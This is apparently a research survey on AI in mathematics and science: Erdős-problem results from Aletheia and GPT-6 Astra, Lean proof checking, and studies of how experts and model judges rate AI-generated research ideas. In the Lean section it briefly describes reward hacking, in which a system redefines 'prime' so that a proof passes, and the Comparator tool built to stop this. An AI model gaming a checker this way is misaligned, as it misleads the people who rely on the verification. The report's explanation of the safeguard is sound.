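| Responses that Aletheia's own check accepted as possibly correct | 212 |
| Responses that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct proofs | 63 |
| Answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| New solutions, complete or partial | 4 |

The first human graders, most of whom did not specialise in the relevant areas, quickly reduced the 212 responses to 27 candidates. Specialists examined the candidates closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but they couldn't tell whether it was new. The team left 12 responses out of the final count as too ambiguous to mark, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200 responses, 137 had fundamental flaws.

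The model's own screening cut the set from 700 to 212 and made useful answers at most three and a half times as common. Thirteen of the 200 graded responses were useful (6.5%), compared with 13 known useful answers across all 700 problems (1.9%). Nobody graded the responses the model rejected, so 1.9% is a minimum and the screening's sensitivity is unknown.

Repeated attempts probably made the screening worse. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of flawed proofs, a loop with five attempts at a problem the model can't solve would accept a flawed proof about 23% of the time. Aletheia's check accepted a flawed proof on at least 137 of the 700 problems, or about 20%. Aletheia's actual settings may have been quite different, but Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in programming.

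Human grading wasn't exact either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because an important step cited "standard comparison theorems" without further detail. They still disagreed after a debate, so the paper includes a proof from a different run.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Of the 63 technically correct proofs, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Some problem statements were missing a condition, on Bloom's website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia picked the wrong one because nobody had given it the site's conventions.

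Problem 728 shows how this happens. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, with n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, the gap is 2, and 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440. Without further conditions, the problem is trivial. If b = n, the gap is a and the two products are equal, so the gap can be as large as we like. Erdős presumably didn't intend this, and one way to rule it out is to require both a and b to be smaller than n by some fixed proportion.

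Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that Kevin Barreto announced a proof on the website's forum on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into code that a proof checker accepted. The website's wording of the problem was then vague, and the forum's members concluded that the proof settled only one reading of it. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could also settle the reading they had agreed on. A second machine-checked proof followed two days after the first announcement, and the forum accepted it as a full solution. This second proof shows that gaps of about any chosen multiple of log n occur for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both well below n.

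The checker had correctly accepted both proofs as valid, but it took a discussion among people who knew the subject to establish which one answered Erdős's question.

Even an accurately copied problem can be wrong if the source misstated it. The website transcribed Problem 75, about infinite graphs, accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Aletheia correctly answered the question as written, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated it in that paper. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

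### Answers that were already in print

Nine of the 13 answers to the intended question were not new. For five problems, Aletheia found that a published paper already contained the solution. For the other four, it produced its own proofs, and people later found earlier ones. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had settled an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's working for these four and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions. It could still have learned them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

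Finding earlier work took the team longer than checking the proofs. They at one stage counted nine new solutions, but an early version of the paper gave five and the February 2026 version gives four. The last one removed from the count seems to be the solution to Problem 935, which the later version still lists among the partly new results but classifies as a rediscovery. None of the reductions came from an error in a proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, repeats the older split of five new and eight old.

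OpenAI's GPT-5 had already shown how incomplete the website's records were. In a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems not marked as solved for which it found published solutions, and ten more for which it found substantial partial progress. Anyone who got a correct proof of one of the first ten from a model and then checked the website would have thought the result was new. Something similar happened with Problem 333, when social media users briefly celebrated a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro before Feng's team pointed out that the literature already contained one.

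In Feng and colleagues' experience, rediscovery on this scale is very unusual among human mathematicians. They suggest it happens with these problems because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. There is also a selection effect, because a system that can solve only the easiest problems on a mixed list will mostly solve those that somebody has already settled in passing.

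The four new solutions were modest too. The experts thought none would have made a research paper alone and some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to Problem 652 follows directly from a published theorem, which Aletheia cited with the wrong exponents. The best of the four is for Problem 1051, the question of whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is always irrational when the whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … grow at least about as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c above 1.

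Aletheia's proof that the sum is irrational starts by supposing that it equals a fraction p/q. Let Pₙ be the product of the first n numbers and Rₙ the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onward. Multiplying Rₙ by qPₙ clears all the denominators and gives a positive whole number, so Rₙ is at least 1/(qPₙ). Aletheia then shows that a rational sum would force the numbers to grow very regularly, roughly like L^(2ⁿ) with L above 1. Then 1/Pₙ would shrink roughly like L^(−2·2ⁿ), but Rₙ would shrink much faster, like L^(−3·2ⁿ). For large n, Rₙ would therefore be smaller than 1/(qPₙ), which contradicts the earlier bound. Looking at the tail of a series in this way is a classical idea, although Feng and colleagues found no earlier argument that Aletheia seemed to be following. The team later generalised the result in a research paper, with help from Aletheia.

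The solution to Problem 728 is also new but close to older work. It turns the divisibility question into one about counting carries when a number *m* is added to itself in different bases, and shows that most choices of *m* produce enough carries. Carl Pomerance used the same approach in 2015 on a related question, but with a fixed gap, while the AI proof allows the gap to grow. When forum members asked Pomerance about it, he replied that modifying his 2015 argument should give a similar result, and then wrote one up.

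A perfect proof checker would have narrowed the 200 graded responses to the 63 correct proofs. Four of those were new answers to the intended question, so the share of such answers would have risen from 2% to about 6%. For this system and this list of problems, people would still have had to find those four among the 63 after every mathematical error had been removed.

### What the proof checker Lean guarantees

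Lean, the checker that accepted both proofs of Problem 728, is close to perfect in this sense. A user writes the definitions, the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Mathlib, a community library that supplies ready-made definitions and theorems covering much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

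An AI system that earns a reward for passing the check may look for ways around it. For example, it could redefine "prime" to include every whole number and then prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses an additional program, Comparator, to prevent this. Comparator holds a trusted copy of the statement and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, leaves all the definitions the statement depends on unchanged, and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation. An invalid proof could then pass only because of a bug in the kernel, in Comparator or in the software that isolates them, so the false positive rate for invalid proofs is close to zero.

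The sensitivity is lower because a model's correct argument may rely on a standard theorem missing from Mathlib, and proving that theorem from scratch in Lean can take more work than the argument itself.

Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in a public collection. The agent resolved nine statements (2.5%), which came from seven problems. Four of these problems were clearly resolved, while for two others the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

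The answer to the seventh, Problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density". A set's density is the value that its share of the whole numbers up to N approaches as N grows. For some sets the share approaches no single value, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest values that it keeps approaching. The agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, but it remained open for lower density. All three readings are legitimate, and Lean cannot determine which one to use.

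Lean also does not compare a proof with earlier work, so it would accept a formal version of the 2012 competition solution to Problem 397 just as it would accept a new theorem.

### Choosing the questions first

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Bloom and the research group Epoch AI released in September 2026, addresses most of these difficulties before any model starts work. From 652 open problems, Bloom chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 conjectures in Lean. Where a problem had several formal statements, Bloom picked the one that best represented it, and also reviewed every statement that software had newly translated. An accepted proof is therefore very likely to answer a question worth asking. It is also unlikely to be a rediscovery, because many mathematicians have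 studied most of these problems for decades.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each, which is cheap for results of this quality.

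Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. These were less systematic, but they show how much an exact check can gain from repetition. In all, Astra resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
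| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed, and the total cost was more than $220,000. As in the programming experiments, the model found a few problems easy and could not solve most of them. But Lean would not accept a wrong proof however many attempts the model made, so the only reason to stop was the expense.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets previously found, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that this fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough, although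 its proof doesn't say how large.

Astra also disproved what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected about Problem 74. A model that only repeated what mathematicians had written about these two problems would have favoured the wrong answer to both. Without a checker, a reader could reasonably have mistaken either disproof for a low-probability error.

The 3% score soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. By 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from some source, many of them from a single OpenAI release that month. This total isn't comparable to Astra's score because it combines results from different systems and budgets.

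### Proofs of famous conjectures

The first AI result on a famous Erdős problem came in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had found a counterexample, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed.

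OpenAI's release of 6 October was far larger, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. Unlike most announcements, it included the number of problems attempted. The company had given about 4,000 to an unreleased model, so about 9% yielded a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

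Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean could verify those arguments without anyone reading them, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Judges had to check the other results. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, which Liu attributes to a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider that number of repairs normal for research at this level. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu helped build, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, though mistakes in proofs are often repairable.

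Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so an expert can check it in minutes. Another OpenAI result, from September, showed that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long, and mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement captured the intended claim.

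On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Feng and colleagues could rightly attribute Aletheia's successes to the obscurity of the problems, but obscurity doesn't explain these results. The Riemann hypothesis was perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October papers include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked highest. Too many experts follow the most famous problems for a published solution to go unnoticed for long.

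Counterexamples, which a program can search for and which are often easy to check, made up only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release. Most of the others had to establish a general statement, which requires an argument and not just an example.

### How new the ideas are

A new theorem can rest on old ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. He recognised the trick, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions deeply creative. Apparently nobody had thought to use the trick on either problem before. Each use counts as a novel idea if its proof is correct, though it is a smaller step than inventing the trick.

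Similarly, the paper on zeros of the zeta function introduces a new method for sifting numbers but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who doubted that the paper was very original and another who said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Both may be right, since the first was assessing the method and the second was assessing the theorem.

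The unit-distance counterexample more plausibly involves a new method. It uses number theory to solve a problem in plane geometry, and Liu reports that many mathematicians consider it worthy of a top journal for that reason. Nine of them wrote an explanation of the argument.

It is sometimes unclear whether an idea came from the model. When OpenAI published ten results in August, all with Lean proofs, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. For the October release, OpenAI provided the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. A literature search can't find unpublished ideas, and without fuller records outsiders can't trace where the model got them.

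Assessing a proof's ideas takes time, even with full records. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their explanations of Astra's five solutions as placeholders until experts write proper papers. On a first look, they think the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, but they say that deciding which arguments are distinct is subtle and subjective. This work grows with the number of correct proofs, and a faster proof checker doesn't reduce it.

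## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Most research ideas begin as proposals to try something, and unlike a formal proof, a proposal cannot be checked until someone has tried it. A laboratory with more proposals than it can test has to rely on judges, usually experts, to guess which ones will work. To study how accurate these guesses are, a team at Stanford University had experts rate ideas from people and from a language model, then paid other researchers to carry out some of the ideas.

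### A blind comparison of human and model ideas

For the first part, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language models. Of these, 49 wrote one proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals; 24 did both. Every proposal was for a new way of prompting a language model, because such projects need little computing power.

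The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It searched for related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, such as factuality, coding and safety. Software removed near-duplicates, and the model ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. The reviewers saw three groups of 49 proposals: the human ones, the model ideas that the model ranked highest, and the model ideas that Si picked by hand. Only 17 ideas appeared in both model groups.

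To make the groups comparable, the team matched each human proposal with a model idea on the same topic. All the proposals followed one template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan, and a language model rewrote them in a single style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the model's proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance. The groups may still have differed in length, because the model's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

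These are the average scores per idea, on scales from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by the model | Model ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both groups of model ideas scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ideas, whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Only the hand-picked model ideas scored significantly higher on excitement in all three tests. The model ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was never significant.

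The human writers were probably not offering their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with 56% of the placements. Chance would give 50%, and the same measure gives 72% for papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10).

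Of the 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. The software counted an idea as a duplicate if the similarity between its embedding and any earlier idea's was above 0.8. This rule becomes stricter as the pool grows. If two different ideas had a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold by accident, an idea compared with 1,000 earlier ones would have about a 63% chance of being wrongly discarded. The true number may therefore be higher than 200, though the team chose the threshold after looking at pairs of ideas. Even if it were 600, 85% of the samples would be duplicates.

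### The same ideas after three months of work

In the second part, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, without saying where they came from. Nineteen researchers received an idea from a human and 24 received one from a model. All the researchers had three months, and they spent an average of about 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could adjust experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

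Four of the scales were the same as before:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

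The model ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four scales. The model ideas started significantly ahead on all four and ended behind, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty. That test overstates the evidence, because four or five reviews of the same paper provide little more evidence than one review about whether models or people produce better ideas. The study therefore shows that the model ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

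Chance in which ideas were selected may also explain some of the drop. The 24 model ideas averaged 6.00 for effectiveness beforehand, compared with about 5.5 for all the model ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. Each idea's score came from only two to four reviewers, so ideas that scored above their group's average would tend to fall back at a second rating, regardless of what happened in between. Measured from the group averages, effectiveness fell by about 1.4 points for model ideas and 0.3 for human ideas. This narrows the gap between the two drops from 1.8 points to about 1.1, which is still large on a scale where most scores lie between 3 and 7.

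Poor execution is a less likely explanation. The reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers who carried out the human ideas spent more time on them (113 hours against 94) but were less familiar with the topics. In six projects, all based on model ideas, the researcher replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. Excluding these projects did not change the conclusions.

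Ratings of the proposals correlated only weakly with ratings of the finished work on most scales, and among the model-generated ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as papers. A laboratory that chooses projects by such ratings gains little. For example, if the correlation were 0.2 and the laboratory carried out only the top-rated tenth of its proposals, those projects would on average turn out about a third of a standard deviation better than projects picked at random.

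### Why reviewers overrated the model's ideas

A proposal has no results, so the reviewers often imagined good ones. One wrote about a model's idea for reducing social bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. Once the experiments had been run, nearly all the reviewers took the results into account, along with weak baselines and heavy computing requirements that few had considered before. For example, a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks was hardly better than a simple prompt asking for empathy.

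This explains why scores fell, but it doesn't fully explain why the model ideas fell so much further, since the human proposals had no results either. One likely reason is that the human writers had already filtered out some weak ideas. Someone who has worked on prompting for years has seen many plausible methods fail and tends not to propose similar ones. Little of that experience is in the text that models learn from.

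Unfamiliarity probably also made the model ideas harder to criticise. A reviewer reading a familiar kind of proposal may remember a similar method that gained only a point or two. With an unfamiliar proposal, the reviewer has no such failures to recall and must rely on the proposal's own account of why it should work, which a language model can write convincingly whether or not it is true. Reviewers who reward novelty and give little attention to feasibility will then accept many low-probability errors along with the novel ideas.

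Researchers also change their ideas during a project, usually because a result forces them to. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) ran a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing the version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this.

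### Old ideas that reviewers took for new ones

The model ideas' novelty scores fell by a point, although the methods had not changed. Working code may have made it easier to see that a method with an impressive name resembled an existing one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for such resemblances directly. They gave 13 experts a total of 50 research documents written by language models, most of them from the kind of agent that Si and colleagues had built. They told the experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to find the source, rather than to rate its novelty. The experts chose documents close to their specialities and often spent more than an hour on one, whereas reviewers in the blind study had spent about half an hour on each proposal.

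Gupta and Pruthi then asked the suspected sources' authors whether they agreed. In 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the source authors confirmed the experts' finding that the method matched a published one step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Including claims that could not be confirmed, the share was 36%. The 50 documents include ten that earlier papers had presented as examples of their systems' output. Gupta initially judged that six of those ten overlapped substantially with prior work. If the source authors confirmed all six, the other six confirmed cases came from the remaining 40 documents, a rate of 15%.

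Peer reviewers objected that the paper had no control group of human-written proposals and that experts who presume plagiarism are likely to find it. The agent also received related papers before it wrote anything, so some resemblance was to be expected. Gupta and Pruthi replied that people find more bugs in a program when they assume it has some, that the source authors provided an independent check, and that the agent was instructed not to copy the papers it retrieved. The developers of the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers and supplied some of the documents, argued that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind common among human authors.

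For a human baseline, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to search existing peer reviews of 990 human-written papers for complaints about copying. Reviewers had made serious complaints about 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. This isn't a fair comparison, because nobody had told those reviewers to look for plagiarism. A proper control would have mixed human proposals in with the ones the experts reviewed. Without one, we don't know whether models copy more than people do.

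A good part of what experts rate as novel may already be in print, which is a problem for a laboratory that wants new ideas. The copied ideas are a different kind of mistake from low-probability errors. They may have been quite probable for the model, since they could have appeared in its training data or search results, and were unusual only to the people who read them. Checking for low probability under the model would not have identified them, and the plagiarism detectors that Gupta and Pruthi tried were also inadequate.

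### Hypotheses rated by the authors of preprints

All of these studies used small groups of experts from one field. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed scientists who had written recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle, its background and the scientists' hypotheses from each preprint. The team discarded any text that came too close to giving away the scientists' answer, then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 models, including the one that had done the extracting, and asked for new hypotheses. Each scientist received five hypotheses that differed as much as possible.

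The team invited about 112,000 scientists, and 6,749 took part. Removing incomplete and careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Each set contained scores from 1 to 9 for a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and for the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

Scientists cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be expensive.

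They also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own. When the embedding similarity between a model's hypothesis and the author's rose by 0.1, ratings rose by about 0.34 points for probability and 0.23 for feasibility, and fell by 0.32 for novelty. Willingness rose by 0.13 points more than those ratings predicted, for a total increase of roughly 0.2 points, which is modest on a nine-point scale.

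Bao and colleagues describe the scientists' preference for hypotheses similar to their own as a bias, and in part it probably is. But the scientists had already studied the question, and many had presumably found evidence for their own hypothesis, so they had good reason to think a similar one was true. A similar hypothesis would also suit the methods and equipment they already had. Nobody tested the models' hypotheses, so we can't tell from the survey how often the scientists turned down a good one.

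More senior scientists, as measured by citations, were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them about as highly as junior scientists did. Unlike in the blind study, everyone knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may explain some of this reluctance.

The models also rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which is a prediction that an expected effect will be absent. An example is the prediction that exposure to a pollutant makes no difference to a process it might well affect. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so significantly less often. For 90.6% of the papers that proposed a null hypothesis, no model proposed one.

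Bao and colleagues suggest that one reason models propose fewer null hypotheses than human authors is that they see few null results in training, because journals publish fewer of these than positive results. Preference training might be another reason, but base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The comparison also favours the human authors, who may have had preliminary results or written the hypothesis after seeing that the effect was absent. Even so, the gap persisted when the models received the paper's full introduction or could search the web. The gap affects a small part of the range of ideas, but it is awkward for a laboratory because finding that a popular method does not work can save a lot of effort.

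*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024) reports an older survey that gives a rough base rate for ideas of this kind. Research group leaders rated more than 4,000 model-generated ideas tailored to their own work. They gave 25% of the ideas a 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest, but the most common score was 1. Ideas that combined concepts with a high predicted citation count scored no better than ideas that combined random concepts.

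### Models mostly propose to combine things

Rating ideas one at a time doesn't show whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the full range of models' ideas with the range in published research. They extracted the main idea from each of 11,683 published papers, mostly recent ones from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier studies that could have led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and had each model propose its own idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used. On a sample, its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

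Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 23% to 39% of model ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, about a third of their ideas mainly combined one thing with another, compared with 2% of the human ideas. People were much more likely to replace part of an existing method (9% against 1%) or to separate two things that others had treated as one.

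The design of the task explains some of this gap. A model that is given a few papers and asked to find gaps across them will naturally try to connect them, while the human authors did not start from those particular papers. The human ideas had also been through experiments and peer review, while the models' ideas were first drafts. As Li and Chen point out, the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. Still, rewording the prompt did not change the preference, and giving two of the models summaries of the full papers did not make their ideas more like the human ones.

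Ideas can also be good individually when their range is narrow. The model that scored the ideas rated those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as slightly more specific and less formulaic, on average, than published human ones. Yet 35% of Sonnet's ideas would have had to address a different kind of gap to match the human distribution.

The results of the two 2026 studies conflict on whether reasoning before answering helps. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as those of human authors, and more varied than those of other models. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, turning on reasoning raised the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% in Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the two teams measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured how much the hypotheses differed in meaning, and two hypotheses about quite different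 mechanisms can both propose combining existing work. Chen and colleagues had the cleaner test because they compared each model with and without reasoning, but they did so for only two models.

### From the models of 2024 to those of late 2026

The ideas that people carried out came from a model released in June 2024. The survey's models ranged from GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, and the comparison of distributions included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the studies tested a model like GPT-6 Astra, which has since resolved five of Erdős's conjectures. Most also asked the model for an idea in a single attempt, whereas current agents can run an experiment and revise the idea before anyone sees it. The average scores and the share of copied ideas are therefore probably out of date, and they don't show that current models have worse ideas than researchers.

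The preference for combining existing work appeared in every model that Chen and colleagues tested, including those from 2026, so it is more likely to persist. Expert ratings should also remain weak, mainly because experts judge the ideas before there are any results. Better models could make these ratings even less reliable if their proposals become persuasive faster than they become accurate. This doesn't settle whether automatic novelty ratings would do better than experts.

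At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out and reviewing one idea cost about $2,900, not counting computing. Testing all of the roughly 200 distinct ideas on a single topic would have cost nearly $600,000. If agents can now do the same work reliably for much less, a laboratory could test most of its prompting ideas and would have little need to rate the proposals. That would help less with ideas that a three-month experiment could not confirm or rule out, including many in alignment research.

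## Language models as judges of novelty and soundness

A laboratory with thousands of proposals can rarely pay experts to read them all, so many systems that generate research ideas use a language model to rate those ideas. A model judge is cheap and fast, and was probably trained on more papers than any one expert has read. But in the tests published so far, model judges have been bad at recognising ideas that aren't new, and they have approved most weak research plans.

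### How a model judge works

To use a language model as a judge, a developer gives it a prompt containing a rubric and the idea, and asks for a verdict with reasons. In the rubric, the developer may only ask whether the idea is novel, or may also specify what doesn't count as novel, such as a simple combination of common methods. Many developers also retrieve related papers and add their abstracts to the prompt, since the model has no other access to work published after its training.

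A judge can score ideas one at a time or pick the better of two. Comparing pairs needs no fixed scale, but the order of the two texts can affect the verdict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open-weight models compare answers to general chat requests. When the team swapped the order of two answers, the judge picked a different winner 55% of the time. Developers therefore often run each comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

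### Scores that cluster in the middle

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a test built from 1,381 papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It includes only papers whose reviewers nearly agreed about novelty. A language model condensed each paper into a short research idea and merged the reviewers' comments into one justification. The model being tested reads the idea along with the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers cited in the original paper, scores the idea from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), and explains the score.

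They measured accuracy with macro-F1. For each score from 1 to 5, precision (P) is the share of ideas given that score that deserved it, and recall (R) is the share of ideas deserving that score that received it. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the five F1 values, so a rare score counts as much as a common one. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the seven models, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. Its F1 values for scores 1 to 5 were 0, 16.7, 32.2, 37.3 and 0.

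This is a very poor result. Given how many of the 277 test ideas deserved each score, picking scores at random would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while a judge that always answered 3 would be off by only 0.86. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that deserved it.

The explanations looked much better. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about overlap with earlier work and 86% of their points about what was new, with almost no unsupported claims. But they also added about as many points as the reviewers had made. A long enough list will include the reviewers' points without showing which of them should decide the score, so the high coverage is weaker evidence of expert-like reasoning than it seems. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the reviewers had seen the results and were rating novelty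 and significance together.

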